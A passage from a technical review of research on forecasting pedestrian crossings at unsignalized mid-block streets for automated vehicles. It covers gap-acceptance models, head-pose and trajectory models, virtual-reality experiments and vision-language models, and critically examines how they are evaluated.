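which gives a probability of 86%. With a two-second gap it would be 41%, and with a four-second gap 98%. The probability is 50% at 2.2 seconds, and almost all the uncertainty lies within a second of that. Small measurement errors therefore matter. If the tracker misjudges a two-second gap by 0.3 seconds, the estimate changes from 41% to either 26% or 57%.

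The negative weight on waiting time means that people who have waited longer are less likely to take a given gap. Yannis and colleagues suggest that people who are willing to wait are more careful. The pattern could appear even if waiting makes no one more careful, because the impatient people have already crossed. The explanation hardly matters for forecasting, as long as the pattern holds on the street where the car is driving.

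The effect of parked vehicles is harder to interpret. In this model they make crossing more likely, perhaps because they take up part of the road and shorten the distance over which people are exposed to traffic. But in a second model, which estimates the length of the gaps people accept, people beside parked vehicles accepted longer gaps. Yannis and colleagues do not resolve this conflict.

The formula gives the woman across from the pharmacy, who has 4.3 seconds before the car arrives, a 99% chance of crossing, even if she has just reached the kerb and there are no parked vehicles. This is far too high, because the Athens sample contains only people who eventually crossed there and leaves out anyone who gave up, went elsewhere or was waiting for a bus. The formula therefore estimates the probability that someone who is going to cross will take this particular gap. A car must multiply that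 by the probability that the person wants to cross here. If one in five people at this kerb wants to cross here, her chance of crossing falls from 99% to about 20%.

The model also implies that the car's speed affects the forecast. A car 30 metres from the man by the parked vehicles arrives in 2.2 seconds at 50 km/h, which gives him a 49% chance of crossing. At 30 km/h it arrives in 3.6 seconds, and his chance of crossing rises to 96%. Slowing early gives the car more time to stop but also makes people more likely to cross, so a planner that calculates the probability only once, before slowing, will be using an outdated figure.

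Gap acceptance models can easily achieve high accuracy on a data set with many very short or very long gaps, since nearly everyone refuses a one-second gap and takes a twelve-second one. Accuracy can then be high even if the model predicts poorly in the dilemma zone, where some people accept a gap and others refuse it. *Gap acceptance probability model for pedestrians at unsignalized mid block crosswalks* reports 96% accuracy for a logit model fitted to video from 13 crosswalks in Shanghai. The model's inputs include the number of people waiting and whether the pedestrian is at the kerb or on the median. Scoring only the gaps in the dilemma zone would be a better test.

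### Changes of pace and driver yielding

Pedestrians often begin deciding whether to cross before they reach the kerb. *Head movements predict pedestrian crossing decisions earlier than walking speed*, by Theisen, Bergen and colleagues, summarizes street observations that divide the approach into three phases. People first walk at a steady pace, then slow down to judge the traffic, and finally either speed up to cross or slow further to stop. Because both those who will cross and those who will wait slow down in the middle phase, a model that treats slowing as a decision to wait will be wrong about many people who are only checking the traffic.

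According to Rasouli and Tsotsos, walking pedestrians take more risks than standing ones, possibly because their own motion helps them judge a vehicle's speed and distance. They also take more risks when walking in the same direction as the traffic, with the approaching car behind them. A person walking along the sidewalk is therefore a harder case for the car than someone who has stopped at the kerb, and leaves it less time to respond.

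Drivers also react to pedestrians. Terwilliger and colleagues used software to search about 200,000 miles of human driving in Greater Boston for clips in which someone probably crossed in front of the car. They checked the clips by hand and kept 284 approaches in which the recording car was moving and first in line, and the pedestrian was alone or in a group of fewer than five. The sample includes crossings at lights and marked crosswalks as well as jaywalking.

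In 34% of the approaches, the driver slowed enough for the time to arrival to increase before the pedestrian entered the car's path. In the other 66%, it did not increase beforehand, so Terwilliger and colleagues go too far in concluding that pedestrians tend to cross only when vehicles slow down in this way. The data also include no one who decided against crossing, so we can't tell from them how often a driver slowed and the pedestrian did not cross.

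The Boston recordings are more useful on whether people judge gaps by distance or time. Yannis and colleagues found that distance explained accepted gaps better than speed did, and took this as a sign that people find distance easier to judge. But a gap in seconds is distance divided by speed, so accepted gaps would grow with distance even if people ignored it. A fairer test is whether people allow themselves less time in front of faster cars, as they would if they judged by distance. In Boston, pedestrians had less time when they entered the path of a car travelling at 20 to 30 mph than at 10 to 20 mph. However, some of the slower cars may have been yielding, which would bias the comparison.

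If people do leave less time when crossing in front of faster vehicles, this is a serious problem for automated vehicles, which need more warning at higher speeds.

### Looking before crossing

Rasouli and Tsotsos report that how often people look at the traffic before crossing depends on whether there are signals or markings. Most look, but some don't, particularly in groups, where one person may rely on another to check. Rasouli and Tsotsos also cite a study in which people distracted by electronic devices were 75% more likely to miss things in plain view, so a phone user may face the car without noticing it.

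In Vinkestijn and You's figures for the PIE videos, 73% of future crossers had a turned head four seconds ahead, compared with 37% of other people. If 20% of the people near a kerb are going to cross, seeing a turned head raises the probability to 33%, and seeing a head turned away lowers it to about 10%. Both probabilities are well above the 2% braking threshold in the earlier example, so head orientation alone can justify easing off sooner but not ignoring someone.

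The pattern of looking over several seconds is more informative. Theisen and colleagues describe a study in which researchers attached motion sensors to the heads of people walking along a sidewalk. Those who were going to turn and cross moved their heads more, and the researchers could detect this on average 3.8 seconds before the person's path changed by more than 20 degrees. That is enough time for a car to stop gently from about 44 mph. But a car would have to measure head movement from a small, noisy image instead of from sensors on the head.

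People who walked straight towards the road and then stopped no longer looked both ways but watched the approaching vehicle. A steady stare at the car can therefore mean that a person is waiting, while repeated head turns in both directions suggest that the person is looking for a gap in traffic. The two may look identical in a single image, and the half-second observation window common in video work is probably too short to capture several head turns.

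Human observers don't seem to need to see a pedestrian's head either. In another study that Theisen and colleagues describe, viewers watched traffic videos and predicted whether pedestrians would cross. Hiding only the head or only the legs did not significantly worsen their predictions, but hiding the whole body did. This suggests that posture and movement in the rest of the body provide much of the same information as the head, so a model that already uses them may gain little from adding the head.

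### Interaction forces and a hidden Markov model

Zhou, Liu and colleagues designed a model specifically for unsignalized mid-block crossings. The model, which has a hidden Markov component, combines head orientation with a measure of how the surroundings influence the pedestrian, called the multivariate interaction force. This resembles social-force models of crowds, in which people move as if other people and objects were pushing or pulling them.

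1. The system tracks the pedestrian and the vehicles around them.
2. It converts the situation into forces. In a typical force model, the destination pulls the person forward, and an approaching vehicle pushes back harder as it gets closer. Zhou and colleagues include forces from other pedestrians, vehicles and the environment.
3. It adds the pedestrian's head orientation as a separate observation.
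4. It updates the probabilities of the hidden states. These are conditions that no sensor can measure directly, such as "waiting" and "crossing", and each makes some observations more likely than others.
5. It projects those probabilities forward to obtain a forecast.

A small example with invented numbers shows how steps 4 and 5 work. Suppose the model gives a woman a 30% chance of being in the crossing state. In each half second, someone who is waiting has a 20% chance of switching to crossing, and someone who is crossing has a 90% chance of staying in that state. Before any new observation, her probability half a second later is

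0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

The system then observes a weak push from traffic and a head turned to the road. If this combination occurs 60% of the time in the crossing state and 30% of the time in the waiting state, the updated probability is

0.41 × 0.6 / (0.41 × 0.6 + 0.59 × 0.3) = 0.58

To forecast, the model repeats the first calculation without a new observation. This gives 61% half a second ahead and 62% one second ahead. The observations matter less the further ahead the model predicts, and the forecast eventually settles at 67%, a figure that depends only on the switching rates.

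Zhou and colleagues use a "dependent" hidden Markov model, which relaxes the standard assumption that each observation depends only on the current hidden state. This could matter here because people turn their heads towards an approaching car, which links head direction to the force from traffic. A model that treated the two as independent would count some of the same evidence twice.

The model recognized the pedestrian's current intention with 91.5% accuracy. Its accuracy was 88.7% when predicting half a second ahead and 85.1% when predicting one second ahead, higher than that of the other models in the comparison. The 6.4-point drop is modest, but by the earlier calculations, one second of warning is enough for a hard stop only at about 16 mph or less, and the system delay uses up all of a half-second warning.

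The abstract gives these percentages but not the number of pedestrians, the share who crossed, or how many of the errors were false alarms and how many were missed crossings. The percentages also do not separate the effect of head orientation from that of the forces.

### Models that combine motion and head pose

Kooij and colleagues did measure that effect, using 58 short sequences recorded with a stereo camera behind a car's windshield. Four men took part at eight locations. In each sequence, one of them walked towards the road alone and either crossed or stopped at the kerb. The recordings were made on real streets, but the behaviour was staged because the drivers and pedestrians followed instructions.

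The model is a dynamic Bayesian network, which links hidden conditions and measurements by probabilities and updates them at every video frame. In the model, a person is either walking at their own speed or standing still, and three conditions affect the probability of switching between the two.

- The car and the pedestrian may be on a collision course. The model judges this from how close they would come if both kept their present speeds.
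- The pedestrian may have seen the car. A head turned to within 45 degrees of the camera counts as seeing it, and once the model concludes that the person has seen the car, it assumes that the person stays aware of it.
- The pedestrian may have reached the kerb, where people who decide to wait usually stop.

At each frame, the network predicts the new state, corrects it with the latest measurements, and merges similar possibilities to keep the calculation manageable. It repeats the prediction step 16 times to forecast a second ahead.

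Kooij and colleagues then tested versions of the model with some of the conditions removed. They scored each version by the average logarithm of the probability density it assigned to the person's true position one second later. Higher scores are better, and a rise of 0.7 means the density doubled. The table gives the scores for people on a collision course with the car.

| What the pedestrian did | Movement only | With head orientation | With collision course | With both | With both and the kerb |
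|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did not see the car, crossed | −0.33 | −0.17 | −0.59 | −0.34 | −0.48 |
| Saw the car, stopped | −1.26 | −1.13 | −0.80 | −0.70 | −0.33 |
| Saw the car, crossed anyway | −0.13 | −0.15 | −0.25 | −0.27 | −0.90 |

For people who stopped, head orientation raised the score by only 0.13 by itself and by 0.10 when added to the collision course. The kerb's location raised it by 0.37. Head orientation helped more for people who had not seen the car. A model given only the collision course predicted that they would stop, and adding head orientation corrected much of that error, raising the score by 0.25.

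More accurate head orientations improved the model's predictions for some pedestrians and worsened them for others. When Kooij and colleagues replaced the software's estimates with hand-labelled orientations, the full model's score rose from −0.33 to −0.12 for people who stopped and from −0.48 to −0.32 for those who had not seen the car. For people who saw the car and crossed anyway, it fell from −0.90 to −3.67, so the model gave their true positions about a sixteenth of the density it had given before. These sequences had been left out of the training data, so the model predicted that anyone who saw a dangerous car would stop. The hand-labelled orientations raised the probability it assigned to these people having seen the car, and therefore to their stopping.

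They regard the low score as useful because it could alert the system to unusual behaviour and make it fall back on a simpler model. But a car especially needs to predict when someone will look at it approaching and step out anyway. The alert can come only after the person has begun to depart from the forecast, when much of the warning time has gone.

Computing the extra cues also slowed the full model to 200 milliseconds per frame on a desktop computer of the period, compared with 70 for the version based on movement alone. In the tests, this delay offset much of the benefit of recognizing a stop a few frames earlier, though faster hardware would reduce it.

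Schulz and Stiefelhagen, in *Pedestrian Intention Recognition using Latent-dynamic Conditional Random Fields*, used similar inputs in a different kind of model. A hidden Markov model learns which observations each state tends to produce. A conditional random field skips that step and learns directly which labels fit a given series of observations. In the latent-dynamic version, each label has its own few hidden states. "Stopping", for instance, might include a phase of steady walking and a phase of slowing down. The model gives every possible sequence h of hidden states a score, based on how well it fits the observations X and how plausible the changes between states are. It then converts the scores to probabilities:

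P(h | X) = exp(score of h) / sum of exp(score) over all possible sequences

The probability of a label at a given moment is the total for all the hidden states that belong to it.

Schulz and Stiefelhagen tested the model on 78 sequences from a public set of recordings by the carmaker Daimler. Head pose brought no significant improvement over position and speed in predicting whether someone approaching the road would stop or cross. But head pose alone worked better than speed alone in predicting whether someone walking along the sidewalk would turn into the road. Most of the people who turned had first looked clearly towards the oncoming car, while their speed had barely changed. Turning in from the sidewalk may be the more relevant case mid-block, where people often walk along the street before crossing.

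The model recognized stops late. About 1.25 seconds before people stopped, the average probability it assigned to stopping was still below 2.5%, and that probability rose quickly only in the last third of a second. This was partly because Schulz and Stiefelhagen had labelled everyone in the training data as "crossing" until five frames, or 0.3 seconds, before the stop, so the model wasn't trained to predict stops any earlier. They wanted a late, steep rise to avoid false activations.

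Information about the car may give more warning of a crossing than watching the pedestrian's head does. *Context Model for Pedestrian Intention Prediction using Factored Latent-Dynamic Conditional Random Fields* (Neogi, Hoy and colleagues, 2019) combines the pedestrian's movement and location with the distance and speed of the approaching vehicle. The model has separate layers of hidden states, one to follow changes in movement and another to follow changes in traffic. The data were about 100 sequences from a university campus in Singapore and about 100 from JAAD, a public collection of dashboard video.

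Neogi and colleagues' model predicted with 70% accuracy that a pedestrian would stop at the kerb, at least 0.9 seconds ahead on average. Adding the vehicle's distance and speed accounted for at least half a second of that lead time. They compare the 0.9 seconds with 0.38 seconds for the best earlier system, but the earlier figure comes from only 13 sequences in the Daimler recordings, where the pedestrians weren't reacting spontaneously to traffic. The gain from adding vehicle information is better evidence because it was measured by comparing versions of the model on the same data.

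Much of this work concerns whether a walking person will stop. An early, correct prediction makes the ride smoother by avoiding a needless stop. Preventing a collision depends more on predicting whether a person standing still will start to cross, but Schulz and Stiefelhagen excluded such sequences, and Kooij and colleagues recorded none.

### Models that use tracks alone

Some systems predict crossings without any information about the pedestrian's head. In *Estimating pedestrian intentions from trajectory data*, Šikudová, Malinovská and colleagues predicted crossings near marked crosswalks from position and heading, using data from an automated car's sensors. For each pedestrian they calculated the distance to the crosswalk, the distance to the edge of the road, the distance between the two along the kerb, and the angle between the person's heading and the direction of the crosswalk. They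 took these measurements at two moments 0.6 seconds apart, and counted a person as crossing if they entered the road within three seconds.

Six of the seven methods tested recognized more than 90% of people who were less than a second from crossing. At one to three seconds before crossing, the two best methods did about as well, while the others fell to between 80% and 90%. These results are good for such simple inputs, and they extend further ahead in time than those of the head-pose models. But they depend partly on the crosswalk, which an unmarked mid-block street lacks.

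Linear discriminant analysis had the best overall score but raised many false alarms. It recognized 96% of the crossing samples but also flagged 24% of the others as crossings. Most pedestrians in the original data weren't crossing, so Šikudová and colleagues repeated the crossing samples until the two groups were about equal, and they balanced the test data the same way. Precision on the balanced test data was 81%. If only one sample in ten were a crossing, precision would fall to about 31% at the same error rates, and roughly two out of three alarms would be false.

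Roadside sensors can produce cleaner tracks because they don't have to separate their own movement from the pedestrian's. They may also detect someone whom a parked van hides from an approaching car. In *Trajectory tracking and prediction of pedestrian's crossing intention using roadside LiDAR*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues mounted a lidar unit, which works in the dark, about seven feet up on a pedestrian signal in Reno, Nevada. Software removed the background, grouped the remaining points into people and vehicles, and followed each one from frame to frame, tracking about 95% of them correctly within 30 metres. A neural network then used each person's position, speed, direction and distance from the crosswalk to predict whether they would cross.

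Zhao and colleagues' network was also about 95% accurate, without any information about the head. But the data came from a single intersection and covered only 15 minutes (9,000 frames at ten per second). They divided the sidewalk into zones and predicted whether a person would cross before leaving the current zone, rather than within a fixed time. The zone nearest the crosswalk was four metres long, which takes about three seconds to walk, so some of the correct predictions may be for people who were already stepping off the kerb. The network also learned the paths people usually take at that corner, so another site would need its own recordings.

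### Causes, near-collisions and driverless cars

Researchers usually have to infer from a recording why people acted as they did. If a driver slows and a pedestrian crosses, the pedestrian may have responded to the car, or the driver may have responded to a pedestrian who was going to cross anyway. Terwilliger and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data what would have happened if the driver had not slowed. Rasouli and Tsotsos point out that it can be hard to tell from a recording even whether someone noticed a car. Some researchers therefore stop people after they have crossed and ask them about their decision, though people may misremember or give the answer that makes them look careful. Experiments in virtual reality avoid part of the problem, because the researcher controls what the car does.

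Dangerous encounters are also rare in samples of this size. Even if none of 284 crossings came close to a collision, the true rate of near-collisions could be as high as about 1%, which would be far too high for a fleet that encounters thousands of pedestrians a day. Staged recordings don't supply these dangerous encounters either. Kooij and colleagues labelled some sequences "critical" because a collision would have followed if neither side had stopped, but nobody was in danger. A model can therefore score well on all of these data sets without having been trained or tested on the behaviour that leads to a crash.

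Humans drove the vehicles in nearly all of these encounters. Pedestrians might treat a driverless car in much the same way, because, according to Theisen and colleagues, they rely mainly on a vehicle's movement, and most start to cross before they can see the driver's face. Researchers can test this on real streets by making an ordinary car look driverless. Rasouli and Tsotsos describe studies in which the driver wore a car-seat costume, or steered from the right-hand side while a dummy driver sat on the left.

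Studies with disguised drivers show how people react to a car with no visible driver, but not what they will do after months of living with cars that nearly always stop. Rasouli and Tsotsos suggest that some people may step in front of automated vehicles to make them change course or stop. If pedestrians learn that they can safely take shorter gaps, a formula fitted to crossings in front of human drivers on Solonos Street will underestimate how often they step out.

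## Virtual-reality and simulator experiments

A researcher who builds a virtual street decides when each car arrives, how fast it travels and whether it brakes. If more people then cross in front of the braking cars, the braking is probably the cause. Researchers can rarely establish this from street recordings. Participants usually wear a headset that shows them the street and records their head direction many times a second. Some simulators instead project the street onto the walls and floor of a room.

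Participants in a simulation can't be run over, so the cars can behave in ways that would be unacceptable on a test track. *Analysis and Prediction of Pedestrian Crosswalk Behavior during Automated Vehicle Interactions* (Jayaraman, Tilbury and colleagues, 2020) included virtual cars that travelled at 35 mph and reacted to a person in their lane only within 10 metres. Even at their maximum braking of 8 m/s², they needed 15 metres to stop.

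Virtual-reality experiments produce far more mid-block crossings than public driving data. Kalatian and Farooq (2021), in *A context-aware pedestrian trajectory prediction framework for automated vehicles*, searched four public datasets recorded from instrumented cars. They found no mid-block crossings in Lyft's 2.5 hours of driving, at most 55 among the 23,056 pedestrians in Waymo's data, and 47 in PIE. In nuScenes, their filters returned 200 candidates, some of them in parking lots and private driveways. Their own virtual-reality experiment produced 3,276 crossings.

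### Forecasting the rest of a crossing

Kalatian and Farooq recruited 180 people at four public sites in and around Toronto. Each participant stood on a virtual sidewalk at a mid-block crossing without signals and crossed when it felt safe, about 18 times on average. Depending on the round, the street was one-way, two-way or two-way with a median, with lanes 2.5 to 3 metres wide and a speed limit of 30, 40 or 50 km/h. The rounds also varied in time of day (day or night), weather (clear or snowy) and traffic, which ranged from 530 to 1,100 vehicles per hour, or one every 6.8 to 3.3 seconds on average. The analysis covers only the rounds in which all the vehicles were automated.

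The software recorded each person's position, head orientation and distance to the approaching vehicle every tenth of a second. The model uses one or two seconds of these measurements to predict the person's positions over the next one or two seconds. It starts from the first steps of a crossing, so it can help a car estimate when someone will be clear of its lane, but not whether a person at the kerb will step off.

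The model is built around a long short-term memory network, or LSTM, which processes a series one step at a time and carries a memory forward. In the standard form, each unit of the network updates its memory c and its output h as follows:

new c = f × old c + i × g

h = o × tanh(new c)

The gates f, i and o are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory to keep, how much new information to add and how much of the result to pass on. The new information, g, lies between −1 and 1 because the tanh function maps any number into that range. The network calculates each gate from the latest measurements and the network's previous output, using the same S-shaped curve as the logit model of gap acceptance. Training sets the weights in these calculations.

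Suppose a unit's memory is 0.8 after a man has walked steadily forward, and he now slows down. If f is 0.9, i is 0.5 and g is −0.6, the new memory is 0.72 − 0.30 = 0.42. With o at 0.7, the output is 0.7 × tanh(0.42) ≈ 0.28. If f were close to 1 and i close to 0, the memory would hardly change. This lets an LSTM retain information about a glance at the car from a second ago, which simpler recurrent networks have difficulty learning to do.

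Kalatian and Farooq combine the different kinds of data in four steps.

1. At each tenth of a second, the pedestrian's two coordinates, head orientation and distance to the vehicle enter the LSTM layers together.
2. After the last step, these layers output a list of numbers that summarizes the whole series. In the best versions the list usually has 100 entries.
3. The model adds the context to the list: road type, lane width, speed limit, traffic flow, weather and time of day.
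4. Further layers, in which every input can affect every output, convert the list into future coordinates.

Training penalizes the model's error both at the final output and directly after the LSTM layers, so the LSTM has to produce a reasonable forecast without relying on the context.

### What each input adds

Kalatian and Farooq trained versions of the model with and without each input. The table gives each version's error in centimetres after it had observed one second of movement. The errors come from cross-validation, in which researchers repeatedly hold back part of the training data to check the model.

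| Inputs | 1 s ahead, no context | 1 s ahead, with context | 2 s ahead, no context | 2 s ahead, with context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 22.8 | 16.2 | 43.4 | 21.4 |
| Position and head orientation | 19.4 | 15.5 | 31.0 | 22.8 |
| Position and distance | 21.2 | 18.3 | 39.3 | 25.5 |
| All three | 17.7 | 13.4 | 28.0 | 17.5 |

Without context, adding head orientation reduced the error of the two-second forecast by more than a quarter. With context, adding either head orientation or distance alone increased the error, and only adding both reduced it. This interaction may be real, since a glance at a car 10 metres away means something different from a glance at one 60 metres away. It could also be due to chance, because each figure is the best result from many configurations, up to 243 for the versions with context.

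On separate test data, the model with all the inputs had an error of 26.1 centimetres one second ahead and 36.4 centimetres two seconds ahead, about twice the cross-validation figures. A version that observed two seconds of movement had looked the most accurate in cross-validation, with an error of 8.3 centimetres one second ahead, but its error on the test data was 27.1 centimetres. Kalatian and Farooq did not repeat the comparison of head orientation and distance on the test data, so gains of a few centimetres in the table may not be reliable.

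Adding context reduced the error by 7%, or two centimetres, for predictions one second ahead and by 12% for predictions two seconds ahead. The version with context also had extra layers, which may account for part of the improvement.

Snow and darkness tended to raise the forecast error, while lower speed limits and lighter traffic reduced it. Cars also need more warning in snow. The virtual snow changed only what participants saw while they walked on a dry indoor floor, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people cross on ice.

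A later experiment gives a cleaner estimate of how much head orientation improves prediction. Li, Feng and Krueger (2026), in *Eye Gaze-Informed and Context-Aware Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction in Shared Spaces*, had 51 people walk across the path of automated shuttles travelling at 15 km/h in a virtual shopping street without lanes or crossings. They tested their prediction model only on people absent from the training data. Using two seconds of movement and the distance to the shuttles, the model predicted positions two seconds later with an error of 23.9 centimetres. The best version with head orientation reduced the error to 23.2 centimetres, and the best with eye direction reduced it to 22.9. Combining eye direction with context, such as the approach angle and whether the shuttle would yield, reduced it to 21.9.

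Even exact head orientation improved the forecast by less than a centimetre. The headset may have reduced the benefit of eye direction, because its narrow field of view makes people turn their eyes less than they would on a real street. Li and colleagues also smoothed each person's track with a filter that normally averages later positions with earlier ones. If this one did, the observed track already contained some information about later positions, which would help explain an error of only 0.3 centimetres half a second ahead. A car can't smooth its data this way, so the relative gains are more informative than the errors.

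### One forecast by hand

Kalatian and Farooq compared their model only with another LSTM. The simplest alternative is a constant-velocity forecast, which assumes that people keep walking at their present speed and in their present direction. If a man walked from 0.3 to 1.5 metres into the road during the last second, his speed is 1.2 metres per second, so he is forecast to be 2.7 metres into the road in one second and 3.9 metres in two.

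If the pedestrian speeds up at once to 1.6 metres per second, he will be at 3.1 metres after one second and 4.7 after two, so the forecast is wrong by 0.4 and 0.8 metres. Kalatian and Farooq report a root mean square error, which is the square root of the average squared error over all the predicted moments. In this example, with errors calculated every tenth of a second, it is 25 centimetres for the one-second forecast and 48 for the two-second forecast. Their model's average test errors were 26 and 36 centimetres.

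One second ahead, the constant-velocity forecast's error is about the same as the model's average error, even though the man has sped up by a third. Two seconds ahead, the forecast is clearly worse. If he had sped up by only 0.2 metres per second, its two-second error would have been 24 centimetres, well below the model's average. One example can't settle which method is better, because the model's average includes people who sped up, slowed down and stopped. But a network with 100 units per layer should beat this forecast before anyone puts it in a car, and the published results don't show that it does.

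### The test on real trajectories

Kalatian and Farooq also applied their design to the 47 mid-block crossings in PIE. They retrained it on the PIE data, so the result doesn't show whether a model trained in virtual reality works on a real street. Because they had no head orientations or distances for PIE, they used the car's speed and the pedestrian's position in the image instead. For context, they used the type of road, the number of lanes and the car's speed when it first detected the pedestrian.

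Adding this context reduced the error from 38 to 31 pixels one second ahead, and from 79 to 45 pixels two seconds ahead. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 31 pixels is about half a metre for a person 15 metres away and almost a metre for one 30 metres away. These figures also come from cross-validation. Kalatian and Farooq cut the 47 crossings into as many as 2,051 samples and don't say that they kept each person's samples together, so the model may have been tested on people it had already seen.

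### Forecasts made at the kerb

Two other experiments predicted whether people would start to cross. *Cross or Wait?* (Zhang, Kalantari and colleagues, 2023) used data from two linked simulators at the University of Leeds. A driver sat in a moving simulator while a pedestrian stood in a room with the same street projected around them, and each could see the other's movements. The 32 drivers and 32 pedestrians took part in pairs, and all were told to imagine that they were in a hurry but wanted to pass safely.

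Zhang and colleagues predicted whether a pedestrian or a driver would go first in a simulator experiment. The pedestrian waited behind a virtual bus stop until a tone sounded, then stepped forward and saw a car three to seven seconds away. Half of the crossings had zebra markings, where pedestrians had priority. The pedestrian crossed first in 836 of the 1,279 trials. Zhang and colleagues based their predictions on the car's time to arrival, how long the pedestrian had waited before the tone, and whether there was a zebra crossing. They added the age and gender of both people, and questionnaire scores for risk-seeking and for how much each person valued other people's interests.

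The neural network was 90.2% accurate, with an F1 score of 92.5%. A logistic regression using slightly different inputs was 85.8% accurate, with an F1 score of 89.2%. Almost all the gain came where there was no zebra crossing, with accuracy rising from 80.2% to 88.9%. At zebra crossings, every method was about 91% accurate, with an F1 score of about 95%. If 91% of the pedestrians crossed first there, a rule that always predicted crossing would do equally well.

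An automated car couldn't use the questionnaire scores, and it would have no driver to complete a questionnaire. The best accuracy using only the time to arrival, the waiting time and the type of crossing was 85.8%. The higher figure may also be inflated, because Zhang and colleagues divided the trials at random, so the same people appeared in training and testing. With 40 trials per pair, a person's age and questionnaire scores could have identified them, and the network could have learned what that individual usually did.

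Accuracy was also lower when the car was fewer seconds away, which leaves less time to correct a wrong forecast. When people did cross, the best model's prediction of when they would start was off by an average of 0.43 seconds. At 30 mph, a car travels almost six metres in that time.

Jayaraman and colleagues studied a setting closer to a mid-block encounter with driverless cars. Thirty people, averaging 22.5 years old, wore headsets and walked on a treadmill that let them move in any direction. They carried balls across a two-lane, one-way street at an unsignalized crosswalk, making 540 crossings in all. The automated cars appeared three or five seconds apart and drove defensively, normally or aggressively. Participants earned a bonus for finishing quickly and keeping their distance from the cars.

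At the start of each gap in traffic, the model predicts whether the pedestrian will take it. Its inputs are the car's distance and speed, and the pedestrian's speed, waiting time, distances from the kerb and the crosswalk, and share of the last second spent looking at the cars. It uses a support vector machine, which finds the boundary that best separates accepted gaps from refused ones.

The model was 88% accurate, with a precision of 75%, a recall of 73% and an F1 of 0.74. People had refused 70% of the gaps, so always predicting a refusal would have been 70% accurate. Removing the car's distance lowered the F1 to 0.63, while removing gaze raised it slightly, to 0.75. Jayaraman and colleagues suggest that anyone who wants to cross looks at the traffic, whether or not they then go. Everyone in their experiment wanted to cross, so it could not test whether gaze helps identify who wants to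 cross.

To forecast a path, the model combines this decision with a simple description of movement. It assumes that a person is approaching the crosswalk, waiting, crossing or walking away, and moves at a constant speed in each case. Suppose a woman is standing at the kerb when a gap opens, and the model gives her a 70% chance of taking it. Because this is above 50%, the model predicts that she will cross. With a delay of half a second and a speed of 1.7 metres per second, she would be 4.25 metres into the road after three seconds. A constant-velocity forecast would keep her at the kerb, because her current speed is zero. If she starts after one second and walks at 1.5 metres per second, she will be three metres into the road. The model's error is then 1.25 metres, and the constant-velocity forecast's error is three metres.

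In the experiment, this method had lower errors than a constant-velocity model, and its advantage grew at longer horizons. The horizons extended beyond five seconds, which is enough warning to brake gently from 45 mph. But a vehicle that brakes when the risk is a few percent would need the probability rather than a yes-or-no prediction with a 50% cut-off.

### Vision-language models and first-person video

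A vision-language model takes images or video together with a written question and answers in words. In *Decoding Pedestrian Crossing Intention from Egocentric Vision via Vision Language Models*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) gave such models two-second clips of what pedestrians saw in the virtual shopping street with shuttles and asked whether the person would cross or yield in the next second. Accuracy and delay were as follows.

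| Model | Accuracy | Delay per clip |
|---|---|---|
| Always the more common answer | 56.7% | none |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, without extra training | 63.2% | 0.33 s |
| The same model, told to reason in several steps | 59.4% | 3.78 s |
| Smaller video network trained for the task | 72.7% | not given |
| Qwen3-VL-2B, after extra training | 77.7% | 0.12 s |
| GroundVQA, after extra training | 78.9% | 0.007 s |

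Written reasoning made the forecast slower and less accurate. A forecast that takes 3.78 seconds arrives well after the one second it was supposed to predict, and a car at 30 mph travels about 50 metres in that time. In one example, the written reasoning described a shuttle as still moving when it had stopped for the pedestrian. Extra training on similar clips worked much better. Giving Qwen3-VL-2B the person's gaze direction, position and speed raised accuracy further, to about 83%. The general-purpose models tested had only two to eight billion parameters, so the results don't show what the largest current models could do.

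The camera in these clips is on the pedestrian's head, so a car would have to receive the view, or the forecast, from a device such as smart glasses worn by the pedestrian. The method is therefore better suited to warning the wearer than to controlling an approaching vehicle, which has to deal with pedestrians who wear no device.

### How virtual crossing differs from real crossing

In *Behavioural gap assessment of human-vehicle interaction in real and virtual reality-based scenarios*, Martín Serrano, Izquierdo and colleagues (2024) tested 18 people at a real crosswalk in Alcalá, Spain, and in a virtual copy of it. In both places, a car approached at 30 km/h and braked to a stop, either gently or more sharply. In half the trials, a light on the car's front turned from red to green to show that the car was yielding.

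Without the light, people felt less safe and hesitated longer in virtual reality than in real crossings, and the car was closer by the time they decided to cross. With the light, the car's distance when they decided did not differ measurably between the two settings. People watched the car for longer in virtual reality in every condition, mostly after they had started to cross, and they walked slightly more slowly. A predictor trained on the virtual crossings without the light would therefore predict that people step off later than they really do, which is more dangerous for a car than predicting that they step off too early.

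Other comparisons found the opposite problem. *Road crossing decisions in real and virtual environments* (Feldstein and Dyszak, 2020) compared how 30 people responded to an approaching vehicle in each setting. In virtual reality, people seemed to judge by the vehicle's distance instead of the time left, which reduced their safety margins. *Pedestrian Crossing Decisions in Virtual Environments*, by Schneider, Maruhn and colleagues, repeated one procedure with a headset, in a projection room and on a test track. The vehicle's speed affected which gaps people accepted in both simulators, but not on the track. Virtual experiments may therefore exaggerate how much pedestrians neglect speed. The Boston street recordings also left the extent of this neglect unclear.

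These results may conflict because the tasks differed. The car in Alcalá always yielded in the compared trials, so a cautious person waited for it to slow down. When a car keeps its speed, a person who misjudges that speed can accept too short a gap without feeling reckless. In other studies, results from real and virtual settings partly agree. The review *The Use of Virtual Reality to Alter Physical Activity* cites one in which people accepted gaps of similar length in both settings but waited longer in virtual reality.

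Jayaraman and colleagues compared their virtual-reality participants with published field data and found similar accepted gaps and walking speeds. People crossed at 1.68 metres per second in virtual reality and 1.58 on real streets. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two groups were different people facing different traffic. The field data on accepted gaps came from Athens, where vehicles averaged 25 km/h, while the virtual cars approached at 56 km/h.

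The absence of danger is only one reason behaviour might differ. *Virtual street crossing and scanning behavior in people with hemianopia*, a study of people who have lost half their visual field, lists poor perception of speed and depth, a narrow view and predictable scenarios as limits of its virtual street. Sharper displays and added sound might improve the perception of speed, but the scenario would still be predictable. After a dozen crossings, a participant may have learned how the cars behave and that something always follows the tone. Schneider, Ratter and Bengler point out that repeated crossings can also reduce motivation. They add that scripted scenes usually lack the distractions of a real street; participants in the Leeds simulator, for example, were not looking for a shop or answering a message.

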